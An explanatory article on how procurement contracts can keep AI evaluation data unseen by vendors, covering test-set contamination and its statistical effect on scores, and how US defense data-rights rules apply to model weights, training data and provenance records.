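# Procurement contracts that keep test data unseen by the vendor for independent AI evaluation

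## What held-out data are and how a vendor's model can learn them

An organization buying an AI system usually wants to see a test score before it pays. The score predicts how the system will do in use only if the model had to work out the answers during the test. If the training data included the questions, or something close to them, the model can return remembered answers, and nobody can tell from the score alone how many it remembered. Buyers therefore keep some test questions from the seller. Because the seller normally controls the model, the training data and often the computers the model runs on, much of this secrecy depends on the terms of the purchase contract.

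The acquirer is the buyer, usually a government agency in the cases below. The vendor is the company that sells the system, whether or not it trained the underlying model. The evaluator tests the system independently of the vendor.

The acquirer, vendor and evaluator have different interests even when all of them behave well. The acquirer cares about how the system will perform on next year's work, which no test contains. The vendor gets paid when the system passes, whether it passes through skill or by memorizing the test. A vendor whose system fails also has a sound engineering reason to ask which items it got wrong, but once its engineers use those items to repair the model, the items are no longer useful as a test. The evaluator wants to inspect the vendor's development process, parts of which the vendor may regard as trade secrets. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and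 Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that contractors may be reluctant to share artificially generated training data because they regard it as intellectual property.

### Four kinds of dataset

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Some language models have billions of them. The weights and the model's code together determine its outputs. During training, a program runs the model on examples and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The same weights come to store both general skill and memory of particular examples.

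The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions, distinguishes four kinds of data that developers and testers use at different stages.

| Dataset | What it is for | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | The developer fits the weights to it | Yes |
| Validation set | The developer checks learning on it and picks settings, such as the number of layers in a network | Yes |
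| Developer's test set (in the manual, "test dataset") | Developers and testers both measure the finished model on it, so that their results are comparable | Yes |
| Held-out set (in the manual, "independent test dataset") | Testers measure the model on material the developer has never had | No |

The official name "test dataset" is easy to misread as meaning the secret set, and the manual's glossary defines it in almost the same words as the independent set. In practice, testers share the test set with developers and withhold the independent set. A developer's test set can give an unbiased result the first time it is used, but after the developer has studied the errors and changed the model, it works more like extra validation data.

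Under the manual, a held-out set must not share any instance with the other three sets. It must also represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike the training data, so that testers learn how well the model performs when conditions change. The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so the division into four sets is a useful guide for buying a chatbot or coding agent, but not a binding rule.

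According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, teams commonly create held-out sets by setting aside 10 to 30 percent of their data before training, then dividing that portion into a set for the developers and one or more independent sets for outside testers. This works if the acquirer owns the data and makes the split. If the vendor collected the data, it has had the supposedly independent sets from the start, which is a good reason to follow the guidebook's advice that test professionals help split the data.

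Large language models pose a harder problem, because their developers train them on much of the public web and there is no single dataset to split into training and test data. The acquirer has to write new test items, use its own unpublished records, or go to a third party such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST now tests submitted models on unreleased data in a closed environment, according to its *AITE Overview*.

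### What contamination does to a score

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in anything used to train or tune the model.

Suppose a contract requires a score of 85% on a test of 500 items, and the vendor's model can truly answer 80% of items of this kind. Suppose also that it has memorized a random quarter of the test, 125 items, and gets all of those right. On the remaining 375 it performs at its real level and gets 300 right. The total is 425 out of 500:

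0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 100 = 60 + 25 = 85

The system passes, though memorizing a quarter of the test adds only 5 points, because the model would have answered 100 of those 125 items correctly anyway. In general, a model with a true score of *p* percent that has memorized a fraction *m* of the test gains *m* × (100 − *p*) points. A model just below the pass mark can therefore pass by memorizing a small part of the test. One that truly scores 84% reaches 85% by memorizing one item in sixteen, about 31 of the 500.

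Scores also vary by chance, since a different 500 items would have been slightly easier or harder for the model. For a true score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or about 1.8 points, and the 95% range is 1.96 times that, about 3.5 points either way. An uncontaminated model with that true score will score between 76.5% and 83.5% in nineteen tests out of twenty. It will reach 85% by luck in roughly one test in 400, while the contaminated model will reach it slightly more than half the time.

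A larger test reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for contamination. With 5,000 items, the sampling error falls to about 1.1 points, while a model that has memorized a quarter of them still gains 5 points. The error bar can even mislead. An evaluator who sees a score of 85% on 500 items, and doesn't know that some were memorized, will report a range of about 82% to 88%, which excludes the model's true score of 80%.

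NIST's 2026 report on the statistics of AI tests, AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been in that set. The acquirer is paying for generalized accuracy but can observe only benchmark accuracy. Contamination raises benchmark accuracy without improving generalized accuracy much, if at all.

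### How test items reach a model

Publication is the most obvious route. The example's figure of a quarter of a test is plausible. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, reports finding 27.7% of the items of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, in a single public training corpus. For ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the share was 32.6%. Presence in a corpus does not prove that any given model memorized the items, and a careful vendor may have filtered them out. Filtering is hard, though, because, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, people quickly copy new tests into code repositories, forums and derivative datasets.

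More direct evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task test in which models repair real bugs in 12 public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an exercise in which one model spent up to 15 turns per task prompting three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reveal what they remembered. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human-written fix or verbatim details of the problem. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible, in one case while recalling release notes for the software. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it gives no estimate of how much this raised their scores. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test,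 both because of this exposure and because the grading was faulty in many of the tasks.

A secret test can leak during the test itself. If a model runs only on the vendor's servers, the evaluator has to send every question there. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 212 papers that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, exposing about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. The total may be somewhat high, because the reviewers assumed the full dataset was used when a paper gave no sample size and its researchers did not reply. Whether OpenAI trained on any of these samples is unknown. Exposure depended on the terms of service. Under the policy at the time, OpenAI could train on what people typed into the consumer website but did not train on what customers sent through its programming interface.

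Balloccu and colleagues argue that evaluators' questions are better training material than web text, even without the answers, because they come with instructions on how to do the task. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect using data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Companies that serve their own models to the site receive all the prompts sent to those models. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, but the result is what one would expect from training on data similar to the test.

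People also give test items to contractors directly. The vendor receives the developer's test set by design. It can also receive held-out items less formally, in a bug report with examples attached or through a subcontractor who labels data for both the test and the training set. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* also warns that restricted tests may then enter other models when companies pool datasets or train one model on the outputs of another. Some developers include test items on purpose to raise their scores, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists this among the common mechanisms of contamination.

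None of these routes requires an exact copy. The same paper counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of an item as contamination, since they preserve its structure in different words. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which masked or otherwise altered test items improved performance almost as much as clean data from the same field. A vendor could therefore delete every exact match, truthfully certify that it had done so, and still deliver a contaminated model. The manual's rule against a common "instance", if read literally, also covers only exact copies.

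It is less clear how broad the definition should be. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) would have buyers ask whether the model has been exposed to any information close enough in meaning to point to the right answer. That seems too broad for a contract, because a model trained thoroughly on the subject would fail the check. Plenty of material falls between a reworded test question, which is contamination, and a textbook chapter, which is not.

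The last route works even if no test item leaves the evaluator's hands. A vendor that receives scores can keep whichever version of its model scored best, and that score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. To see the effect of selection alone, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, a gap well within the margin of error, yet four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. On the 500-item test, ten variants that all truly score 80% will produce a best score of nearly 83% on average, if their errors are independent. Selection can also happen without anyone intending it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes how a whole field gradually selects methods that suit a popular test, with an effect like reusing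 a validation set.

Evaluators can make the same mistake too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, tells them to adjust prompts and settings on one part of the test items and report results only from a separate part they have not looked at.

### What a contract can control

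Inspecting the finished model for signs of contamination is unlikely to be a reliable substitute for keeping the test data unseen. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a systematic review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, degrees of access to the model and stages of training.

A test method also covers only the model and items that the evaluator has on the day of the test, while most of the routes above involve events before or after it. A contract can cover those events by specifying who may hold the items, whose computers run the test, whether the vendor may store the questions or train on them, and how many scores the vendor receives. It can extend these duties to subcontractors, which procurement lawyers call flowdown. It cannot remove what a model learned before the contract was signed, and a vendor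 that resells another company's model can only vouch for what that company tells it.

Contracts can also require evidence of what a model was trained on and whether the delivered model is the one that was tested. A provenance record documents which data trained a model, where they came from and when the developer used them. An evaluator can use it to check whether a known source of test items went into training, though a record compiled by the vendor is reliable only if the vendor is honest and keeps careful records. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. If the evaluator takes a hash of the weights on the day of the test and the acquirer takes one on delivery, matching values show that the acquirer received the model that passed. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the version of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was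 the one the public could use. However, a hash can't be used to tell what the weights have learned. Retraining, meaning any later change to the weights, will also alter the hash, however minor or serious its effect on the model.

Hashing the weights requires access to the file, and reading a provenance record requires the vendor to hand it over. In US defense contracts, both kinds of access depend heavily on data rights, the government's license to use, copy and disclose technical data or software that a contractor makes or delivers under the contract.

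## Disputes over data rights in US defense procurement since 1984

The US Department of Defense has argued with its suppliers over technical information for more than forty years, mostly about drawings and repair instructions for aircraft, ships and vehicles. Disputes usually start years after a contract is signed, when the department wants to repair a machine, or buy parts for it from another company, and finds that it lacks either the drawings or permission to share them. An acquirer that asks for a vendor's training records after buying an AI system would be in a similar position, although the defense rules were written for drawings and ordinary software.

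### Spare parts and the 1984 statutes

In 1983 and 1984, newspapers and congressional hearings publicized the prices the military was paying for spare parts and simple tools. The best-known example was a hammer that cost the Navy $435. That figure was partly an accounting effect, because the contractor had spread its overhead evenly across cheap and expensive items. The more lasting problem was that many parts had only one possible supplier, because no other company had the drawings or the right to use them.

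In 1984, Congress passed the Competition in Contracting Act, which made open competition the normal way for agencies to buy. The Defense Procurement Reform Act, passed the same year, required the Secretary of Defense to write rules dividing rights in technical data between the government and its contractors. It also set up a procedure for challenging a contractor's claim that its data were restricted. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals later noted in *Dowty Decoto, Inc. v. Department of the Navy* (1989) that these data provisions mostly turned existing military regulations into statute.

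A 1985 defense procurement rule covered cases where contracting officers wanted a privately developed item but lacked the data to let other companies copy it. If the replacement did not have to be identical, officers were to describe the performance they needed and let companies offer their own designs. This approach is reasonable for buying a generator but helps little with a part that must fit inside an existing engine.

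### Who paid, and what the license allows

The government normally licenses technical data rather than buying ownership of it. How broad the license is depends mainly on who paid to develop the item that the data describe. In *The Boeing Company v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2020), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most federal contract disputes, both sides agreed that Boeing still owned data it had delivered with "unlimited rights".

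The present licenses date from a 1995 rewrite of the defense procurement rules. Under the earlier rules, as the proposal for the rewrite explained in the Federal Register (1994), the government got unlimited rights whenever both sides had paid for development, unless the developer asked for exclusive commercial rights and the two could agree on a license. The rewrite made an intermediate license the standard result of shared funding. For items developed for the military rather than for the commercial market, the rules now provide for these licenses:

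| License | When the government usually gets it | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | It paid for all the development | Use the data for any purpose and give them to anyone, including a competitor |
| Government purpose rights | Both sides paid | Use the data itself and share them with other companies for government work, including competing bids, but not for commercial sale. The license normally becomes unlimited after five years |
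| Limited rights (technical data) or restricted rights (software) | The contractor paid for all the development | Use the data or software internally. It may share them outside government only in narrow cases, such as emergency repairs |
| Specifically negotiated license rights | The parties agree on different terms | Whatever they agreed, but no less than limited or restricted rights |

The government gets a broad license to some data regardless of who paid for development. The most important kind is data needed for operation, maintenance, installation or training, which lawyers call OMIT data. This excludes detailed manufacturing or process data. For example, a manual that explains how to replace a pump is likely to be OMIT data, but instructions for casting the pump's housing are not.

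A separate clause covers technical data for commercial products. The Federal Circuit explained in *FlightSafety International Inc. v. Air Force* (2025) that this clause gives the government unrestricted rights in data needed for operation, maintenance, installation, or training (OMIT data) and in a few other categories. The government may use the rest only within government, and may not use it to manufacture more of the product.

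Deciding who paid for development requires a rule about when development ended. The leading decision is *Bell Helicopter Textron* (1985), from the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals (ASBCA), a tribunal for contract disputes with the military. According to the Ninth Circuit, Bell and the government had taken turns paying for successive phases of a research project. The board asked who had risked money to turn an uncertain idea into something workable. It held that an item is "developed" once at least a prototype exists and enough analysis or testing has shown experts that it will very probably work, even if it is not finished or ready for sale. The Department of Defense put this test into its regulations in 1987.

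The test favors a company that arrives with a working prototype, even if the government later pays a good deal to improve it. From 1971, one such company, Dowty Decoto, supplied Grumman, the Navy's main contractor for the F-14 fighter, with holdback bars used in launching the plane from aircraft carriers. Decoto marked every drawing as proprietary. In 1983 the Navy asked it to remove the markings, and it refused. In 1987 the Navy announced that it would ignore the markings and show the drawings to other companies to get competing bids. Decoto sued and won an injunction.

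The Navy's best evidence was a redesign in 1972, when Grumman asked for bars that would last 2,000 launches instead of 700. Decoto requested about $142,000 for the changes and received about $88,000, a cost Grumman passed on to the Navy. The court held that this money had improved a device that already worked. Decoto had two patents on the central mechanism before it had a contract, and the Navy had approved 42 bars of the earlier design for use on carriers. The subcontract said that Decoto would "design, develop, manufacture, test and deliver" the bars, but the judges gave this wording little weight and looked at who had paid for the development.

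The case also raised a flowdown problem, because the standard data-rights clause was missing from Decoto's subcontract. Decoto had found the clause unacceptable, and Grumman had agreed to leave it out. The trial court ruled that the Navy could claim only the rights that Grumman had obtained, which did not include disclosure. The Navy argued that the regulations applied whether or not the subcontract included the clause. The appeals court found no earlier decision on the point and left it open, since Decoto won on the funding question anyway. The result is uncomfortable for buyers because a company two steps down the supply chain negotiated away a term that the Navy had assumed it had.

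The 1995 rules also favor contractors in their treatment of overhead. Companies charge some research to indirect cost pools, general accounts whose costs are spread over all their contracts. Under the earlier rules, such research counted as government funded if a government contract required it. The 1994 proposal treated all of it as private. The government pays a share of its contractors' overhead through contract prices, so it can help fund a development and still receive only the license for privately funded work.

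In 2018 Boeing won a software case on a similar accounting point. It had developed the software under technology investment agreements, which are research agreements outside the ordinary procurement system. The ASBCA's *The Boeing Company* (2018) notes that parties may negotiate for broader software rights than the standard ones. According to PubKGroup's *Failure to Negotiate Data Rights Fatal to Government’s Assertion of Rights*, a summary for government contractors, the board found that Boeing's development costs were not chargeable to a government contract, so the software counted as privately funded. The government lost rights it could have sought when it signed the agreements.

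### A license to data the government does not have

A license determines what the government may do with data but does not by itself oblige a contractor to deliver them. Delivery depends on a separate list in the contract that names each document, its format and its due date. If the list omits the drawings for a landing gear, the government may have unlimited rights in those drawings but no copy to use or give to a competing supplier.

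The Defense Department's policy, quoted in the Federal Circuit's *Boeing* opinion, is to acquire only the data and data rights that an agency needs. This guards against paying for unnecessary documents, but it also requires program staff to predict what mechanics will need in twenty years, when their main concern is usually whether the aircraft will fly.

The defense rules partly protect the government if it wrongly predicts what data it will need. If the contract includes a deferred ordering clause, the government can order additional data during the work and for three years after it accepts the last item. It pays the contractor to convert the data into the required form, copy it and deliver it. In a proposed policy of its own, NASA reasoned that in experimental work an agency may not know at signing what data it will need, and that ordering later keeps it from buying too much at the start.

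Deferred ordering works less well for old equipment or for work the contractor did before the contract. The defense clause covers only data that the contractor generated under that contract, so it would not have covered drawings that Decoto finished before it met Grumman. The three-year ordering period is also short for an aircraft that may fly for forty years. A late order does not broaden the license, so if the contractor paid for the development, the government receives the drawings with limited rights and still cannot send them to another manufacturer.

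### Markings and challenges

A contractor's control over the data it delivers depends heavily on how it labels them. To restrict the government's use of noncommercial data, a contractor must apply one of the legends in the regulations. If it applies none, the government gets unlimited rights, so an engineer who carelessly sends an unmarked drawing can give away valuable rights. The clause for commercial data prescribes no wording, but the government is not liable if it releases commercial data that the contractor left unmarked.

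The government can challenge a contractor's restrictive marking on data if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the marking. The contractor then has a chance to justify the restriction, a contracting officer issues a decision, and the contractor can appeal. The government must obey the marking until it wins, even if the marking is plainly too broad, so an agency that lacks the time or staff for a challenge remains bound by it.

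Boeing and the Air Force had a long dispute over data markings even though the license itself was clear. Boeing had agreed to deliver data with unlimited rights under two contracts for a system to protect the F-15 fighter. It marked the data with its own legend, which, according to the law firm Pillsbury, began by addressing "non-U.S. government entities". The Air Force rejected the deliveries because the regulations did not list this legend. The ASBCA agreed with the Air Force, but the Federal Circuit reversed in 2020. The court held that the list of permitted legends applies only when a contractor wants to restrict the government, so a company may warn third parties in its own words.

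The court sent back the factual question of whether Boeing's wording restricted the government in practice. According to Crowell & Moring's *Contractors May Mark Unlimited Rights Technical Data* (2022), the two sides settled in December 2022, and the Air Force accepted an agreed legend addressed to third parties. That was more than five years after the contracting officer's decision. Boeing had offered early on to use a legend acknowledging the government's unlimited rights, but the Air Force had refused.

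The Air Force did better against FlightSafety, a subcontractor that supplied visual systems for C-5 transport simulators. In 2018 FlightSafety delivered 21 drawings of commercial products it had developed with its own money. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, its longer legend called the drawings "confidential and/or proprietary" and barred anyone from copying or disclosing them without written permission. The Air Force objected that the restrictions would make a later competition for the equipment impracticable.

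FlightSafety argued that, for commercial products, the government could dispute only who had paid for development. Since everyone agreed that FlightSafety had paid, it thought its markings had to stand. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument in February 2025. On FlightSafety's reading, a company could mark a drawing "no rights" and bind the government even if the contract gave the government a license. The court also held that the government may use data needed for operation, maintenance, installation or training (OMIT data) to buy the equipment competitively as well as to maintain it.

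The ruling is useful to buyers, but the facts of the case favored the government. The parties had agreed that three of the drawings were OMIT data, and FlightSafety had accepted in a settlement that the Air Force could treat the other 18 the same way. So the judges did not have to decide how to distinguish maintenance data from manufacturing data, which is often the harder question. They also confirmed that contractors may mark privately funded commercial data if the marking accurately describes the government's rights.

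In the Decoto, Boeing and FlightSafety cases, the government already had the documents and was arguing about their use. An agency could not have started any of these disputes if its contract had never required the vendor to deliver the documents.

### What missing data have cost

The F-35 fighter is the most expensive example. Early in the program, the Pentagon chose to leave much of the aircraft's long-term support to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and did not secure all the data it would need to do the work itself. In 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called this a serious mistake.

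The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined F-35 maintenance in a September 2023 report. In March 2023, the aircraft could carry out at least one of their assigned missions only about 55 percent of the time. More than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. GAO put the estimated cost of operating and supporting the US fleet over its lifetime at about $1.3 trillion. It named missing technical data as one cause of the maintenance problems, along with delays in setting up repair depots and shortages of spare parts and training. Because these causes overlap, the 55 percent figure is poor evidence of how much better data rights alone would have helped.

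Other programs have the same problem on a smaller scale. The military had to justify in writing its decision to buy further support for its H-1 helicopters without competition. The justification, *CJ&A 21-0117*, describes Bell as the only known source with the necessary knowledge, experience, technical data and tools. Another company with perfect drawings might still have lacked the tools, but the fewer data an agency has, the easier such a justification is to write. A 2017 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, quoted in POGO's *Make Sustainment Competitive Again*, concluded that poor access to data with suitable rights makes it harder for the Defense Department to use competition for parts and maintenance.

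The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) campaigns for stronger government rights. Its fact sheet *The Right to Repair for the United States Military* puts maintenance and repair at up to 70% of a program's total cost. It also cites a GAO finding that contractors sometimes bid low on purpose and make their profit on support. If so, an agency that compares only purchase prices can end up choosing the supplier that expects to earn the most from it afterward.

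The department has been slow to correct this. GAO reported in November 2021 that the department had a new policy on intellectual property and a small team of specialists, but had not settled how to staff and fund the team over the longer term. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found that the department had not systematically gathered lessons from its intellectual-property problems during maintenance. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* reports this finding and adds that the Pentagon has no central electronic store for technical data. Different services have bought the same data twice because neither knew what the other had. The institute treats these failures as a reason not to give the department more data, but they are at least as good a reason for it to keep better records.

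### The right to repair

Since 2025 much of this dispute has moved from the courts to Congress under the name "right to repair", the principle that the military should be able to get what it needs to fix its own equipment. According to *Who Controls the Wrench*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, earlier policy encouraged the Defense Department to rely on contractors for long-term support, so the original manufacturer often controlled the repair data. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to put right-to-repair terms in new and existing contracts, as POGO's *Right to Repair Saves Money, Strengthens National Security* reports. The Army can write these terms into new contracts, but to add them to an existing one it needs the contractor's agreement and will probably have to pay for it.

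A statute could apply the same policy to all the services. The House and the Senate both put right-to-repair language in their versions of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy. Senator Warren's office argued in its *Letter to National Defense Industrial Association Debunking Myths About Right to Repair* that either version could help the department obtain data for repairs in the field and save billions of dollars. Negotiators dropped the provisions from the final text, which became law in December 2025.

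The proposal came back the next year, when the House Armed Services Committee approved the fiscal 2027 bill, H.R. 8800, on June 4, 2026, with an amendment from Representative Pat Harrigan. Harrigan's office said the amendment would ensure access to critical technical data for maintenance and repair without dependence on "contractor monopolies", according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). A month later, the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer wrote a letter about contractors' limits on repair data, which were causing the service "significant" issues, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026).

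In late October, Jovovic (2026) still described the question as contentious in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* and urged lawmakers to balance the military's need for data against industry's fear of losing revenue and control. POGO (2026) has since described the bill as almost done. As of early December 2026, right to repair remains a proposal, and the previous year's negotiations are a good reason not to assume that committee approval will lead to enactment.

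### The contractors' case

Contractors have reasonable objections to handing over more data, the most basic being that they paid for the work. *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), from the technology-policy institute ITIF, accepts that the military needs data for maintenance but argues that companies should keep ownership of what they developed with private money. It points out that many of these technologies also have commercial uses. A company that sells the same valve to airlines and the Air Force could lose airline business if a rival got the drawings.

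Disclosing drawings to a competitor is hard to undo, because a court cannot make the competitor forget them. Decoto won an injunction before the Navy sent the drawings to other manufacturers, because the Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and the Navy had none. *Protecting Innovation While Enabling Readiness*, from AIAA, the main US aerospace engineering society, therefore argues for carefully limited access rather than a broad mandate.

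The claim that companies will stop bidding is harder to assess. Boeing told the Federal Circuit that a loss of protection would make innovative companies less willing to work with the government. The court decided the case on the wording of the regulation, so it did not need to test this argument. Senator Warren's office dismisses the industry association's warnings as "unproven conjectures". The claim seems to me true for some suppliers and exaggerated for others.

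In 2018 Sikorsky protested the data rights that the Air Force sought in its competition to replace the UH-1N helicopter. Morrison Foerster's *Sikorsky* (2018) reports that GAO, which hears bid protests, denied part of the protest and dismissed the rest. Sikorsky still competed, and Boeing won the contract that September. This is limited evidence that vendors will compete despite demands for data rights, because large defense companies have few other customers for military helicopters. A software company with mostly commercial customers could more easily walk away.

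Contractors can also fairly complain about vague or excessive demands. In 1988, only four years after Congress had acted to increase competition, the White House budget office wrote to the Pentagon's acquisition chief and described work on a policy that would let contractors keep rights in software and drawings they had developed (OMB 1988). Throughout this period the government has wanted both cheaper spare parts and inventors willing to work with it, and its rules have moved back and forth between these aims.

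### Pricing data before choosing a supplier

The strongest practical lesson is to ask for a price on data while several companies are still competing for the contract, because a bidder that charges too much for its drawings can lose. After the award, the agency may have no other company to buy the data from.

Suppose one bidder offers a machine for $100 million and its repair data, with a license to share them with other repair companies, for $10 million. A second bidder offers the machine for $94 million and the same data and license for $30 million. An agency that compares only the machine prices will choose the second bidder and save $6 million. If it later needs the data, it will pay at least $124 million instead of $110 million, and perhaps more, because the $30 million quote was never part of the contract. An agency that is unsure whether it will need the data can include them in the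 contract as a priced option, which lets it buy them later at a price set during the competition. In this example, the first bidder has the lower expected cost if the chance of needing the data is above 30 percent, because the $6 million saving on the machine is 30 percent of the $20 million difference in data prices.

The contract should also list the documents the agency is buying, their format and the delivery date, and separately state who may use them and for what. Decoto's subcontract shows why the agency should check that the same terms apply to every company that holds the information. Before the award, the agency should ask bidders to identify privately funded components and any restrictions they intend to claim, while the accounting records are fresh and both sides still have a reason to compromise. It should then check the markings when the data arrive. The Air Force won its dispute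 with FlightSafety over restrictive markings, but getting them removed took more than six years.

An agency could avoid some of these disputes by buying unlimited rights to every document, but this would be expensive and contractors would have good reason to resist. A negotiated license can be much narrower. For example, an agency that needs an outside specialist to inspect a design can buy the right to show that specialist the relevant files under a confidentiality agreement, without the right to give them to a rival manufacturer. The contract must also require the vendor to deliver the files or provide access to them.

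## How defense data-rights rules apply to weights, training data and test sets

Under the US defense rules, the government's license to a file depends on who paid for it and what kind of file it is. Accounting records can often show who paid, but classifying an AI system's files is harder because the officials who wrote the categories had drawings, manuals and ordinary programs in mind.

The current text is the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* (2026), in force since February 1, 2026. A class deviation tells contracting officers to use new wording in place of the published regulation. This one replaces Part 227 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the military's additions to the government-wide purchasing rules. Three of its definitions matter here:

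- Computer software means programs, source code, algorithms, formulae and "related material" that would let someone reproduce or recreate the software.
- A computer database is a collection of data in a form that a computer can process. The definition of software excludes databases.
- Technical data means recorded scientific or technical information, including software manuals but not software itself. Financial and administrative information doesn't count.

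A dataset is therefore a database and cannot be software. It is technical data if its contents are scientific or technical. Otherwise, the standard clauses give the government no license to it. None of the definitions mentions models or weights.

The distinction made more sense when a database was a list of parts. Evans and Conroy (2024), Steptoe lawyers who advise contractors, point out in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* that an agency with a good dataset can train its own model to do much the same job as the vendor's without seeing the vendor's source code.

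### What the 2026 rewrite changed

The deviation mostly rearranged the rules. The DFARS previously had one subpart for technical data and another, *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights*, for software. The new text divides the rules by whether the product is commercial, and a single clause covers both data and software for noncommercial products. Its definitions of software and database are almost the same as those in the clause it replaced, the DFARS's *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), so Evans and Conroy's analysis of those terms still applies under new clause numbers.

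The rewrite also mistakenly refers to exceptions 12 to 15 in a list that ends at 11, and the label it prescribes for restricted software cites a clause it removed. Either mistake could lead to a legal dispute, which is a good reason for a contract to spell out its terms.

The government-wide rules, Part 27 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), are also changing. The law firm PilieroMazza says most of the edits are plain-language changes, but a few affect intellectual property. Officials formally proposed the new Part 27 on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Defense contracts follow the DFARS data rules instead of the FAR's, so the deviation matters more for them.

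### Five items and their likely categories

Weights are the hardest item to classify. A file of weights fits the definition of a database well, since it is a collection of numbers that a computer can process, and it does nothing until a program loads it. It also fits the "related material" in the definition of software, since nobody can recreate the model without it. Evans and Conroy treat weights as software and discuss updated parameters as changes to code. That is probably the better reading, because weights control what the program does and nobody looks things up in them. Courts do not appear to have ruled on the question.

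The vendor normally owns the weights, but whether they count as software or technical data affects the government's license to use them. Suppose the vendor delivers a noncommercial model that it trained with its own money. If the weights are software, the government gets restricted rights, which allow use on one computer at a time unless the contract provides otherwise. That limit is awkward for a large model that runs on many processors at once. If the weights are technical data, the government gets limited rights and can use them on any number of its own computers.

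Both licenses let the government share the file with a "covered Government support contractor", an outside firm hired mainly to give the government independent advice on a program. The firm must have no ties to the vendor or its direct competitors, so an independent evaluator could qualify but a rival AI company could not. The government must notify the vendor, which may ask the evaluator to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The evaluator may not decompile or reverse engineer restricted software, and it is unclear whether searching the weights for memorized test items would break that rule.

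Retraining makes it harder to establish who paid for a model's development. The rules require the source of funding to be determined for the smallest practical part of the software, such as a single subroutine, but government-funded fine-tuning may change millions of weights slightly and leave no boundary between old work and new. Evans and Conroy warn that the vendor generally has to prove private funding and may be unable to. The government could then claim government purpose rights, which would let it share the model with competing contractors for government work. A vendor can reduce this risk by freezing the original weights and training a small, separate file of additional weights, which keeps the government-funded work identifiable.

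Training code is clearly software. The settings and scripts for a training run probably are too, because they would help someone recreate the model. The vendor owns the code, and the government's license depends on who paid to develop it. The government gets unlimited rights in code developed entirely at its expense, even if the vendor never delivers it. Restricted rights cover only software that the vendor delivers or "otherwise provides".

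Training data are a database, so whether they count as technical data depends on their subject. Labeled radar measurements are technical data, but novels and chat logs probably are not. Evans and Conroy suggest that contractors consider arguing that their datasets are not technical data, and much of the text used to train a general language model would support that argument. Other people own the copyright in much of that text. The Department of Defense deviation forbids a vendor to deliver someone else's copyrighted material without a suitable license for the government or the contracting officer's written approval, so a vendor that collected text from the web has a legal reason not to hand it over.

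The government's unlimited rights in OMIT data (operation, maintenance, installation or training) are unlikely to cover a model's training set, because "training" here almost certainly means teaching people to use the equipment. "Operation" is a stronger basis for claiming a dataset if the system reads from it while running.

A provenance record is probably technical data, since it describes how the vendor built the model, though any prices in it would be financial information. The rules already require vendors to keep records that justify restrictions on what they deliver, but those records concern who paid for the work and may not show which data went into the model.

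Civilian agencies have a stronger claim to datasets. According to Evans and Conroy, they can obtain the right to use a database within government merely because the contractor used it to perform the contract. A 2026 Federal Register notice describes a civilian procedure in which bidders identify the proprietary data they would use so the contracting officer can decide whether to require its delivery.

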